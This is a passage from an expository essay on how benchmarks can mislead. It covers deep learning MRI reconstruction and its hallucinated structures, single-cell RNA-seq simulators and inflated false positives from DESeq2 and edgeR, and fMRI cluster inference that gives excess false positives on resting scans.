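Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods", whereas the same disturbances hardly affected methods based on compressed sensing. The University of Cambridge publicized the work under the title *AI techniques in medical imaging may lead to incorrect diagnoses*. In the paper, the team was more careful, writing that instabilities should not rule out deep learning because large statistical tests might show that the artifacts are rare. In one experiment, the artifact remained after they added random noise to the harmful disturbance, so producing it did not require that exact disturbance. But this shows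 only that the probability of such an artifact is above zero, and the paper gives no estimate of how often one would occur in a hospital.

### Giving the classical methods the same test

The comparison with compressed sensing had a weakness. Antun and colleagues designed each disturbance to harm a particular network, then applied it to compressed sensing as well. They didn't search for the disturbances that would harm compressed sensing most.

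Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, did search for them. They used ten knee images at fourfold acceleration and designed disturbances for each of four methods: compressed sensing, two trained networks (U-net and the more advanced VarNet), and an untrained network that they fitted separately to each scan. Every method was vulnerable to the disturbances designed for it. Those designed for U-net had a fairly mild effect on compressed sensing, as Antun and colleagues would have predicted, but those designed for compressed sensing also had only a mild effect on U-net.

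Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion for total variation, another classical method, in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. When they searched for the disturbances that harmed it most, as Antun and colleagues had done for networks, they found that the learned methods were more robust.

The two replies undermine the claim that networks are unusually fragile, but neither shows that networks are stable. Darestani and colleagues also caution against ranking the four methods by robustness, because the search may find the worst disturbance for one method and miss it for another.

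Darestani and colleagues then tested changes that could occur in practice. They ran methods developed on fastMRI knee scans on 18 knee scans from another collection. They also tested methods developed on knees on brain scans, and the reverse, and tested methods on the 100 images that a fifth method had reconstructed least accurately. In each case, all the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy, and their ranking mostly stayed the same. Even compressed sensing lost accuracy, since someone has to tune its settings on some dataset.

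One important exception was the second knee collection, which had a different k-space resolution. VarNet was particularly sensitive to this difference until the team adjusted the data by hand. A hospital that did not know about the adjustment would have seen a much larger loss than the published comparison suggests. Networks trained on knees also produced obvious artifacts in some brain images.

The test of small details used 22 knee images in which annotators had marked real abnormalities, and measured the error only in the marked regions. VarNet did best, followed by U-net, the untrained network and compressed sensing, the same order as for overall image quality. Real abnormalities are more relevant to diagnosis than playing-card symbols, but 22 images can't rule out rare failures, and a low average error in a region doesn't guarantee that a radiologist would recognise the abnormality.

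### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The fastMRI project organised public competitions with raw k-space data, which avoided the hidden processing of finished images. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) describe the second one in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*. That competition used 7,299 brain scans, and the organisers held back the full data for 894 of them. Two tracks used scans from Siemens scanners, one at fourfold acceleration and the other at eightfold. In the third, called Transfer, teams reconstructed fourfold-accelerated scans from GE and Philips scanners after training only on the Siemens data.

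Eight groups made 19 submissions. The organisers first ranked them by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast with the reference image and equals 1 for a perfect match. They then sent the top three submissions in each track to six radiologists, who didn't know which team had produced which image. The radiologists looked at six cases per track and ranked the reconstructions by how well they showed the abnormality or, in the Philips scans of volunteers, small signs of ageing.

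The company AIRS Medical came first in all three tracks in both rankings, and in 16 of the 18 cases the reconstruction with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best rating. Second and third place swapped in the fourfold and eightfold tracks, but their SSIM scores were very close (0.960 and 0.959 in the fourfold track), so the swap is better evidence that such small differences mean little than that the score failed. The radiologists also disagreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they reached 0.46 in the fourfold track, 0.39 in the eightfold track and 0.78 in Transfer, where the submissions differed more.

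The radiologists saw only reconstructions that had scored well on SSIM, so the challenge can't show whether they would have preferred one that was eliminated for a lower score.

Using raw data had removed one artifact from the benchmark, but the reference images and the score had introduced another. The reference images contained noise in the air around the head, and teams scored higher on SSIM if they reproduced it. One team set the background almost to zero and lost about 0.3 points, although this choice was clinically irrelevant. When the organisers later ignored the background, that team still missed the final, but another team would have reached the final of the Transfer track. In the 2019 challenge, one entrant had used a separate model to add the noise back.

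The Transfer track exposed a further one. GE scanners remove some extra samples before saving the raw data, whereas the Siemens and Philips files keep them. According to Muckley and colleagues, this can lower a model's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 unless someone adapts the model. Many teams struggled with the GE scans and did better on the Philips ones. The scanners themselves work in much the same way, so part of what looked like a failure on a new machine came from a difference in how the files were written. (GE's version of one scan type also had different contrast.)

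### Invented structures

Some reconstructions contained structures that weren't there. In a fourfold case, a network produced a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. In an eightfold case, another produced a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. A Transfer submission contained a false vessel or a false sulcus (a groove on the brain's surface). Networks also turned abnormalities into what looked like normal anatomy, which may be more dangerous because nothing in the image looks wrong. These images had high SSIM scores, since a small false structure changes only a small part of the image.

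Researchers call such structures hallucinations. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) defines the term mathematically by splitting an image into two parts. The measurements reliably determine the first part. The second, called the null component, has little or no effect on the measurements, so the reconstruction method has to fill it in from its prior.

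In the two-pixel example, the true image (7, 3) is the sum of (5, 5), which the scanner can determine, and (2, −2), which it can't. A method that returns (3, 7) gets the first part right but replaces the second with (−2, 2). Its output matches the measurements exactly, so checking it against the scanner's data wouldn't reveal the error.

An ordinary error map, which subtracts the true image from the reconstruction, would show that something is wrong but not why, because noise and mistakes in the forward model also cause errors. Bhadra and colleagues map the error in the null component separately, and show in simulations that this can reveal hallucinations that are hard to identify on an ordinary map. Their map requires the true null component, so developers can use it on phantoms and fully sampled scans, but a hospital can't use it on a patient's fast scan. When the challenge ended, Muckley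 and colleagues knew of no automatic way to detect hallucinations.

The risk rises with acceleration, because the prior has to supply more of the image. In the 2019 knee challenge, all submissions began to miss abnormalities at eightfold acceleration. In 2020, several radiologists said none of the eightfold or Transfer images would be acceptable. At fourfold, they often saw little difference in how well the finalists' images showed the abnormality. Muckley and colleagues cite a separate study in which radiologists could use learned reconstructions of fourfold-accelerated knee scans interchangeably with standard scans.

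### Diagnoses from accelerated scans

These failures occurred on real patients' scans, but in retrospective tests that were not part of the patients' care. Showing that learned reconstruction has failed clinically would require evidence that doctors using it made worse diagnoses. So far there are some warning signs, but no one has demonstrated a general failure.

The most informative recent test is by van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*. They trained a network on scans from New York and tested it on raw data from 120 patients in Groningen, 25 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Eight experienced radiologists rated how likely each patient was to have such a cancer. The study compared these ratings with biopsy results for patients whose original scans looked suspicious, and counted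 most of the others as negative because their original scans did not.

The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a radiologist rated a patient with cancer above one without. The team accelerated the T2-weighted scans. Radiologists then rated each patient again with standard diffusion scans added. Overall quality is scored from 1 to 4.

| | Standard scan | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
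| AUC, T2-weighted scan only | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| AUC, with diffusion scans | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Perceived overall quality | 2.74 | 2.84 | 2.81 |

The decline wasn't statistically significant on T2-weighted scans (p = 0.08) or on diffusion scans, where it was smaller (p = 0.64). But this doesn't show that performance was equal, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss at sixfold acceleration ran from −0.05 to 0.12, which includes both a small gain and a loss that would matter to patients. Agreement between radiologists on the T2-weighted scans also fell. They rated the accelerated images as slightly better, so their quality ratings would not have revealed any drop in accuracy.

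The standard scan measured everything three times and averaged the results. The threefold accelerated scan used only one of the three repeats, and the sixfold scan also halved the number of k-space lines. Hospitals could adopt this way of saving time, but even the sixfold scan leaves far fewer gaps for the network to fill than skipping five of every six lines would.

Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies in *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*. Learned reconstruction generally preserved image quality and made little difference to radiologists' assessments in most studies that checked them. Exceptions included a study in which radiologists were worse at detecting cancer that had spread beyond the prostate. Ursprung and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the studies were often small and retrospective. Standard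 MRI had also guided the biopsies, so the studies can't show what would happen if doctors chose biopsy sites from learned reconstructions.

Many of these studies scanned patients faster instead of deleting data afterwards, including 15 of the 18 that tested accelerated T2-weighted scans. Deleting data afterwards, called retrospective undersampling, can miss effects of a faster scan, such as changes in how the signal fades during the measurement, or the benefit of giving patients less time to move.

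Hidden processing is still a concern in this literature. For the review's largest test group, 306 patients in an earlier study by van Lohuizen and colleagues, the researchers computed k-space-like data from finished images. This makes the earlier study's acceleration factor harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the result was inflated. The 2026 study used raw data.

Results for other parts of the body are also mostly favourable. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared actual fast and standard scans of 26 patients, using a Siemens product that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of scans without knowing which was which. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, one radiologist rated twofold-accelerated scans of 80 people as equal to or slightly better than standard ones.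 A second radiologist, who rated scans of 21 people, found no significant difference except that the standard scans had less noise. Oscanoa and colleagues describe a heart study in which learned reconstruction cut scan time from 3.0 to 0.9 minutes, but image quality was rated half a point lower on a five-point scale.

Most of these studies measured how good the images looked. *Advancing MRI Reconstruction*, a systematic review, lists several more studies with no significant difference and warns that image metrics may not track clinical outcomes. All the major scanner manufacturers already sell learned reconstruction, so the lack of evidence of harm is somewhat reassuring. But small reading studies would probably miss rare errors, such as an added vessel or a missing lesion.

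The clearest loss of diagnostic accuracy in Ursprung and colleagues' review came from two studies of software trained to find prostate cancer on conventional images. The programs did worse on learned reconstructions, even though the image quality was at least as good. Ursprung and colleagues suggest also training such programs on learned reconstructions, and comparing their results on both kinds of image before a hospital switches.

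## Single-cell RNA sequencing: simulators that leave out properties of real data

Simulators of single-cell data usually estimate their settings from a real dataset and then generate artificial cells that resemble the real ones. Few can reproduce the differences between cell types or laboratories, so users mostly add those by hand, which also gives them a known answer against which to test methods. The artificial cells can match real ones on many simple statistics and still be much easier to analyse.

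### Counts, zeros and batches

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA molecules, or transcripts. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the transcripts of each gene in each cell, producing a table with a row for every gene and a column for every cell.

Many of the counts are zero, and *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* (Lähnemann, Köster et al., 2020) distinguishes two reasons. The gene may be inactive in that cell, or the sequencing may have missed its transcripts, since a single cell holds very little RNA. The table doesn't show which reason applies to a given zero. There are also technical differences between batches of cells. If one laboratory processes the healthy samples and another the diseased ones, these differences can look like effects of the disease.

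Clustering methods sort cells into groups that should correspond to cell types. Batch correction methods are meant to remove technical differences between batches and keep the biological ones. Differential expression methods are used to find genes that are more active under one condition than another.

Researchers can score a clustering method on real data by comparing its clusters with cell types that were sorted before sequencing or labeled by an expert. But neither approach shows which genes a batch affected, and datasets with known answers are scarce. *Crafted experiments to evaluate feature selection methods for single-cell RNA-seq data* (2025) notes that many papers take their "true" labels from the same kind of computer analysis they are testing, which can make the evaluation circular.

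### How Splatter draws a cell

Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, looked through published comparisons of single-cell methods to see which simulators they relied on. They found Splatter in 13 comparisons and the next most common simulator in three. Zappia, Phipson and Oshlack (2017), in *Splatter*, describe its main model, which builds the table in four steps:

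1. It draws an average activity for each gene from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution with many low values and a few high ones. It can also make some genes exceptionally active.
2. It draws a total count for each cell and scales the cell's averages to match, because sequencing captures more transcripts from some cells than from others.
3. It varies each gene's average from cell to cell, using a second gamma distribution. Weakly active genes vary more relative to their average, as they do in real data.
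4. It draws the count from a Poisson distribution with that average. Users can then have it turn some counts into zeros, to imitate missed transcripts.

The last two steps make this a gamma-Poisson model, also known as a negative binomial model. If a gene's average count is μ and its relative spread in step 3 is φ, then

variance = μ + φ²μ², and probability of a zero = (1 + φ²μ)^(−1/φ²).

With φ = 0.5, a gene with an average count of 2 has a count of zero in about 20 percent of cells, and a gene with an average of 0.1 has a count of zero in about 91 percent. So the model produces many zeros even without the optional step that adds more, and Zappia and colleagues found that this step often did not improve the match with real data.

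Splatter can estimate all these settings from a real dataset, but it can't estimate the cell types or batches. To make a cell type, it multiplies the average expression levels of randomly chosen genes by random factors, and the user controls how many genes change and by how much. To make a batch, it multiplies every gene's average by a factor. The model doesn't link particular genes to each other within a cell type, although the expression levels of real genes often rise and fall together.

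Zappia and colleagues tested a clustering method called SC3 on 400 simulated cells in three groups. They gave each gene a 10 percent chance of having its expression changed in a group. Over 20 runs, SC3 mostly recovered the groups well, sometimes almost perfectly. The test's difficulty depended partly on the 10 percent figure, which the researchers had chosen. They warned that a simulation written to test one method can share that method's assumptions, a problem much like the inverse crime in imaging.

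### Sixteen simulators compared with real data

Crowell and colleagues tested 16 simulators that can estimate settings from real data. From 12 published datasets, they prepared 10 reference sets with a single batch and cell type, 8 with several batches, and 8 with several cell types. They ran each simulator only on the kinds of data it could handle. The vast majority could produce only one group of cells unless the user supplied the differences between groups.

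They then compared real and simulated data using summaries of genes, of cells and of the whole dataset. The gene summaries included a gene's average, its variance and the share of cells in which it appears. The cell summaries included a cell's total count, its correlation with other cells and how crowded its neighbourhood is. Three global summaries measured how clearly the batches or cell types separate, for instance by the share of a gene's variance that cell type explains.

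For each summary they computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. For total counts, this means plotting the share of cells at or below each possible total, once for the real cells and once for the simulated ones, and taking the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 70 percent of real cells have at most 5,000 transcripts but only 40 percent of simulated cells do, the gap at 5,000 is 0.3, so the KS distance is at least 0.3. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

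ZINB-WaVE, scDesign2 and muscat had some of the lowest distances between simulated and real data overall, and Splatter ranked in the middle on most summaries. Simulators generally reproduced the cell summaries poorly, with correlation between cells the worst. Most also had large distances on the global summaries. Simulators could often produce plausible cells within one group but got the relations between groups wrong.

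To see whether this affects benchmarks, Crowell and colleagues ran nine clustering methods on the real reference sets and on simulated versions of them. They scored each method with F1, which is high only if a cluster contains most cells of one type and few others. Scores were consistently higher on simulated data. The methods' ranking on simulated data correlated only weakly with their ranking on real data, and rankings also differed between simulators. One simulator, SCRIP, gave almost the same scores and ranking for several different datasets, so those results depended more on the simulator than on the tissue being simulated.

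Crowell and colleagues think the simulated groups were too simple. If every method finds the groups easily, the scores are close together and small differences decide how the methods rank. Errors in the real labels could explain part of the gap in scores between real and simulated data, because even a perfect method loses points when a label is wrong. But label errors can't explain why simulators disagreed with each other, since simulated labels are correct by construction.

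Simulations were more reliable for comparing batch correction methods. Crowell and colleagues tested six methods, using a score that combines how well cells from different batches mix with how well the data keep their internal structure. The methods scored too high on simulated data, but for most simulators the results correlated well with those on real data. The mixing part of the score was much less consistent than the structure part. A researcher could therefore have used these simulations, with some caution, to choose a batch correction method, but not to predict how well it would work.

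### When the more realistic simulator gives the worse ranking

The simulators that best imitated real data didn't always give the most faithful rankings of methods. Muscat was among the best at imitating real data, but its rankings of clustering and batch correction methods were rather inconsistent with those from real data. SPsimSeq was mediocre at imitation overall, but it gave the most faithful ranking of batch correction methods.

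The way Crowell and colleagues measured realism probably explains some of this. They averaged the KS distances over all summaries, and several summaries contain nearly the same information. For example, a gene's average activity and the share of cells in which it appears had a correlation close to 1. A simulator that gets one of them right will usually get the other right, so the average counts the same success twice. If the simulator also matches variances and total counts but places the cell types too far apart, its average distance will be low even though it gets the one property that makes clustering hard wrong.

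Chance may also have contributed, since a few close scores can change a ranking when there are only six batch correction methods and eight reference sets. The contrast between muscat and SPsimSeq is therefore better evidence that realism doesn't guarantee a faithful ranking than that realism and faithful ranking are unrelated.

*A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao, Yang and Yang, 2021) adds some support. It tested 12 simulators on 35 datasets with a framework called SimBench. Each simulator learned from half of a dataset and was judged against the other half, so it couldn't do well by memorising the data. ZINB-WaVE, SPARSim and SymSim did best on almost all of the 13 data properties tested. In Crowell and colleagues' study, ZINB-WaVE and SPARSim were also among the simulators with the most faithful batch correction results, but SymSim was among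 the least faithful.

Cao and colleagues checked whether simulated cell types differed in about as many genes as real ones, but they didn't test whether method rankings carry over to real data. Four of the 12 simulators produced almost no such differences, whatever the real proportion was. Although zingeR and scDesign were not the best at reproducing general data properties, they did well on this check, probably because their developers had built them for studying differential expression. Simulators also had more trouble reproducing relations between properties, such as how the variance of a gene's expression depends on its average, than reproducing most individual properties.

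None of the 12 simulators preserved the differences between patients. This matters when comparing, say, five treated and five untreated patients with 1,000 cells each. If the simulator leaves out patient differences, a method can treat all 10,000 cells as independent and still have the right error rate. In real data, cells from one patient resemble each other, so a few unusual patients can produce a false difference between the groups that thousands of cells seem to support.

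### Realism against a known answer

Imitating real data more closely can make the right answer less clear. If a user tells Splatter to multiply a gene's average expression by 1.5 in one cell type, that gene is differentially expressed and an unchanged gene is not. A simulator that learns the cell types from real data produces more natural differences, but it may estimate an average of 3.0 for a gene in one type and 3.1 in another. The user then has to decide whether that counts as differential expression.

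Experiments don't fully remove this difficulty, because turning down a chosen gene, as in the cell data used to test causal discovery, doesn't give researchers a complete list of the other genes affected. Crowell and colleagues therefore still consider simulation indispensable, but want every benchmark to include a description of how its simulated data differ from the real data. They don't say which summaries of the data matter for which task.

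### Real samples with shuffled labels

Researchers can test for false positives on real data by randomly reassigning the labels "treated" and "untreated". This removes any real difference between the groups, so any difference a method then reports is a false positive, but each sample keeps its outliers and its correlations between genes. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, did this with bulk RNA sequencing, which measures the average activity of each gene across the many cells in a sample.

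They tested DESeq2 and edgeR, two of the most popular tools for differential expression. Both let users set a target for the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported genes that are false positives. In a shuffled dataset, every reported gene is a false positive, so at a target of 5 percent, a tool should report any genes in no more than about 5 percent of shuffled datasets.

One of the 13 datasets that Li and colleagues used had 109 samples from melanoma patients, 51 taken before an immunotherapy drug and 58 during treatment. Only 36 genes appeared in the results of both DESeq2 and edgeR, about 8 percent of the genes that either tool reported. Li and colleagues then shuffled the before-treatment and during-treatment labels 1,000 times.

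| | DESeq2 | edgeR |
|---|---|---|
| Genes reported with the real labels | 144 | 319 |
| Shuffled datasets with more reported genes than the real one | 84.88% | 78.89% |
| Genes reported with the real labels and in at least half of shuffled datasets | 22 (15.3%) | 194 (60.8%) |

The false findings looked convincing. Genes with larger apparent changes in the original data were more likely to be flagged in the shuffled data, and biologists tend to trust large changes. Many of the falsely flagged genes were also related to the immune system, which is what a researcher studying immunotherapy would hope to find.

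Li and colleagues traced the problem to outliers. Both tools assume, as Splatter does, that counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which fitted the falsely reported genes worse than other genes. Suppose a gene has a count of 100 in 49 of a group's samples and 10,000 in the remaining one. The group's average is 298, almost three times that of a group whose counts are all 100. Shuffling the samples still leaves the outlier in one of the two groups, which would explain why the same genes were repeatedly reported. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test uses only the order of the values, so an outlier affects it no more than any other highest value would.

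Earlier evaluations had mostly used simulated data with few samples, and some had already found that the two tools reported too many genes. With so few samples, there is little alternative to simulation, because shuffling the group labels in a real comparison of three samples against three gives only 20 possible divisions. But the simulations did not establish whether the same problem would occur in real data, or how severe it would be.

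A similar test on single cells also found trouble. In *Benchmarking integration of single-cell differential expression* (2023), researchers took normal lung cells from seven cancer patients and split each patient's cells at random into two groups. Several versions of edgeR reported too many differences, although one adapted to data with many zeros did better. Most of the other methods had reasonable control of false positives. (Brain-imaging researchers have used real scans without the effect of interest in much the same way.)

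### A mistake in the follow-up test

Shuffling all the labels shows how often a tool reports false positives but not how many real effects it finds. To measure both, Li and colleagues made partly artificial datasets from real tissue samples. They kept the original counts for some genes that differed strongly between the groups, treating these as the true effects, and shuffled the counts of each remaining gene separately. In their main example, which compared two parts of the heart, only the Wilcoxon test consistently kept its false discovery rate within the target.

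Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, showed that this test had itself created false positives. Most tools first normalise the data, roughly by dividing each count by the sample's total, so that genes don't appear more active in samples that were sequenced more deeply. But the genes that weren't shuffled can give one group higher totals. If its totals are 20 percent higher, a shuffled gene with equal counts in both groups will look about 17 percent less active in that group after normalisation.

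Li and colleagues had used normalisation with every method except the Wilcoxon test. When Hejblum and colleagues gave the Wilcoxon test the same normalised data, it exceeded its target too. When they normalised before shuffling, several methods stayed within the target on the full dataset, including the Wilcoxon test and their own method, dearseq.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*, accepted that the comparison had been biased. They repeated it without normalisation for any method and again found the Wilcoxon test the most reliable. Dearseq's faster version needed about 40 samples per group to keep to its target. Each team's preferred method did well in that team's preferred version of the test, so the choice between the two methods is less clear than the 2022 paper suggested.

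This criticism does not affect the result for DESeq2 and edgeR on fully shuffled data. That shuffling reassigns only the sample labels and keeps each sample's data together, so no group has systematically higher totals. Hejblum and colleagues share the concern about these two tools.

A second reply, *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2024), proposed capping each gene's highest values before running the tools, and tested this on the same 13 datasets. Capping at the 93rd percentile cut the number of false findings on shuffled data by an average of 99.8 percent for edgeR and 98.2 percent for DESeq2. With this cap, edgeR came close to the 5 percent target, but DESeq2 still exceeded it.

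Ge and colleagues object that users have to choose the cap, and that choosing it on the same data they later test can bias the result. They also simulated data from the negative binomial model without outliers, and both tools exceeded their targets with or without capping, which suggests that outliers aren't the only cause. But this evidence comes from a simulator, whereas Yang and colleagues showed a large improvement on real samples, so capping looks like a useful partial repair. *Tool choice matters* (2026) still counts edgeR and DESeq2 among the most widely used tools for bulk data.

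### Simulators since 2023

Ge and colleagues made their outlier-free data with scDesign3, a newer simulator introduced in *scDesign3 generates realistic in silico data for multimodal single-cell and spatial omics* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It first fits a distribution to each gene, which can depend on cell type, experimental condition or position in a tissue. It then models how the genes vary together, which Splatter does not do. It can also produce null data.

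*Systematic evaluation with practical guidelines for single-cell and spatially resolved transcriptomics* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 49 simulators on 152 datasets. About a third of the datasets were spatial, meaning they also record where in a tissue each measurement came from. On a combined accuracy score from 0 to 1, the spatial simulator SRTsim scored highest, at 0.84. A version of scDesign3 scored 0.78, ZINB-WaVE 0.77 and the standard scDesign3 0.76. ZINB-WaVE dates from 2018, so on this measure the newer single-cell simulators are barely better than a good older one.

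Most simulators still reproduce correlation between cells poorly, although SRTsim scored 0.90 on it. Duo and colleagues also scored how well each simulator produced the cell types, differentially expressed genes, batches or developmental paths that a user might ask for. This score had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.01). Lun, a simple older simulator that imitated real data poorly, did best at producing cell types and differentially expressed genes, while scDesign3 was accurate but scored low on these functions. Realism therefore still conflicts with having a known answer, at least in the simulators people currently use.

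None of Duo and colleagues' criteria compares how analysis methods rank on real and simulated data, so we can't tell from their study whether the problem Crowell and colleagues found has improved. Some newer work focuses more on analysis tasks. *Multi-task benchmarking of spatially resolved gene expression simulation models* (2025), a successor to SimBench for spatial data, uses 35 measures, some of which test tasks such as clustering and finding genes with a spatial pattern.

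For that last task, *Systematic benchmarking of computational methods to identify spatially variable genes* (2025) describes a way to simulate realistic patterns with a known answer. The researchers used scDesign3 to fit each gene's activity as a smooth function of position in real tissue. They then shuffled the fitted averages across positions to destroy the pattern, and mixed the original and shuffled versions in different proportions. The patterns come from real tissue, and the mixing proportions set how strong each one should be. The smooth functions are Gaussian processes, though, so a method that assumes a Gaussian process may still have an advantage it would not have on real tissue.

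## Brain imaging: false positives found with real scans that contain no effect

Brain imaging researchers can get data with no real effect by scanning people at rest and analysing the scans as if those people had been doing a task. This is more direct than shuffling labels, which others did with RNA-sequencing samples. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested the standard software on resting scans of 499 people. The software was supposed to report a false effect in no more than 5 percent of analyses, but with one common setting the rate was mostly between 15 and 40 percent. Earlier checks had mainly used simulated noise, which can easily be generated under the same assumptions that the software makes.

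### One test per voxel, and a dead salmon

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, which slightly changes the signal that the scanner records. Every two or three seconds, the scanner takes a three-dimensional picture made up of small boxes called voxels, often about 3 mm across. To find out which parts of the brain respond to a task, researchers run a statistical test on each voxel, comparing its signal over time with the rise and fall they would expect if it responded. The test's p-value is the chance of a match at least that good if the voxel doesn't respond at all.

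According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, early fMRI studies commonly counted voxels as active if their p-value was below 0.001, a threshold 50 times stricter than the usual 0.05. But a typical fMRI image has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 will pass by chance even if none of them responds.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. A standard analysis at the 0.001 threshold found 16 significant voxels, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

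The salmon analysis covered only 8,064 voxels, so about 8 should have passed by chance. Getting 16 isn't very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, which makes false positives tend to come in clumps. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* instead explained the result using 130,000 voxels, the size of a typical scan.

Standard corrections remove this error. One kind controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of 130,000 voxels would need a p-value below about 0.0000004. Another kind limits the false discovery rate, as in the RNA-sequencing studies. Bennett's team tried one correction of each kind on the salmon, and neither left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed the target from 5 to 25 percent.

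Every major software package already offered corrections for multiple comparisons, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 74 percent of the 260 relevant fMRI papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters did.

The salmon is a warning about skipping the correction. Eklund and his co-authors tested researchers' most popular way of making one.

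### How cluster inference works

The Bonferroni correction treats every voxel as a separate test, so it misses many real effects. Real activity usually covers several neighbouring voxels, and noise is less likely to push two neighbours over a threshold than one, as *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains. Cluster inference uses this by testing groups of voxels:

1. Keep every voxel whose p-value is below a cluster-defining threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.001.
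2. Join the remaining voxels that touch each other into clusters.
3. Measure the size of each cluster.
4. Report only clusters above a certain size. Choose this cutoff so that noise alone would produce such a large cluster, anywhere in the brain, in only 5 percent of analyses.

The last step requires knowing how large clusters of noise can get. Two of the main packages, SPM and FSL, calculate this with random field theory, the mathematics of random maps that vary smoothly from place to place. The software first estimates how smooth the noise is. From the smoothness, the brain's volume and the threshold, it works out how many clusters to expect by chance and how much volume they should fill in total. Dividing the total volume by the number of clusters gives the average cluster size. The theory then takes the chance that a given cluster has a volume of at least v to be roughly

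exp(−β v^(2/3)),

where β is set to make the average come out right.

For example, with a brain volume of 1.5 million mm³ and noise with a smoothness of 8 mm (the width at half height of the filter that would produce it), the formulas give roughly these values.

| | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume above the threshold by chance | 15,000 mm³ | 1,500 mm³ |
| Number of chance clusters | 100 | 25 |
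| Average size | 150 mm³ | 60 mm³ |
| Size cutoff for a 5% error rate | 2,300 mm³ | 700 mm³ |

If the clusters were round, the cutoffs would correspond to diameters of about 16 mm for the looser threshold and 11 mm for the stricter one. The calculation for the looser threshold therefore depends more on how noise behaves over long distances.

*Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), the preprint of the 2016 study, describes three assumptions of the theory. The correlation between the noise at two points must fall with their distance r along a Gaussian curve, exp(−r²/2b²). If b is 5 mm, the correlation is 0.14 at 10 mm and 0.0003 at 20 mm. The noise must be equally smooth everywhere in the brain. The cluster-defining threshold must be high, because the formulas for the number and size of clusters are approximations that get worse as the threshold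 falls.

The third major package, AFNI, uses a simulator instead of these formulas. It fills a grid with independent random numbers, smooths them with a Gaussian filter, applies the threshold and records the cluster sizes, then repeats this many times. This method does not need a high threshold, but it still assumes a Gaussian curve and equal smoothness everywhere.

Testing one of these packages on random numbers smoothed with the same Gaussian filter across the whole brain would repeat the inverse crime, but would hide false positives instead of reconstruction errors. With a high enough threshold, the error rate would be near 5 percent regardless of what the noise in real brains is like. According to Eklund and colleagues, researchers had mainly relied on simulated data because scanning people is expensive, even though the noise from a living person in a scanner is very hard to simulate.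 Public collections of scans made it possible to test the packages on real data instead.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

The 499 scans came from healthy volunteers: 198 in Beijing, 198 in Cambridge and 103 in Oulu. The preprint used only the Beijing and Cambridge scans. Eklund's team invented four task schedules, such as 10 seconds of activity followed by 10 seconds of rest, and analysed each scan as if the person had followed them. They then drew random samples of 20 or 40 people. In some analyses they tested whether the whole sample responded to the invented task, and in others they split the sample into two groups and tested whether the groups responded differently.

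They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings, including four amounts of smoothing and two cluster-defining thresholds, which made about three million group analyses in total. An analysis counted as a false positive if it reported any effect. With 1,000 analyses and a true rate of 5 percent, the measured rate should usually fall between 3.65 and 6.35 percent.

The results below combine the study's summary with typical ranges that *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculated from the study's published data. The cluster rows leave out FLAME1, an FSL option that gave much lower false positive rates.

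| Type of test | False-positive rate (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, corrected | Mostly at or below 5% |
| Clusters, threshold 0.001 | 5–15% in most settings |
| Clusters, threshold 0.01 | 15–40% in most settings, up to 70% |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | 5% in many settings, up to 40% |

The permutation test in the last two rows gets its cutoff from the scans, so it doesn't need a formula for the noise. To compare two groups, it moves people between the groups at random thousands of times, records the largest cluster each time, and sets the cutoff so that only 5 percent of these random divisions produce a larger cluster. With a single group there is nobody to swap, so the test randomly flips the sign of each person's whole map, which works only if positive and negative errors are equally likely.

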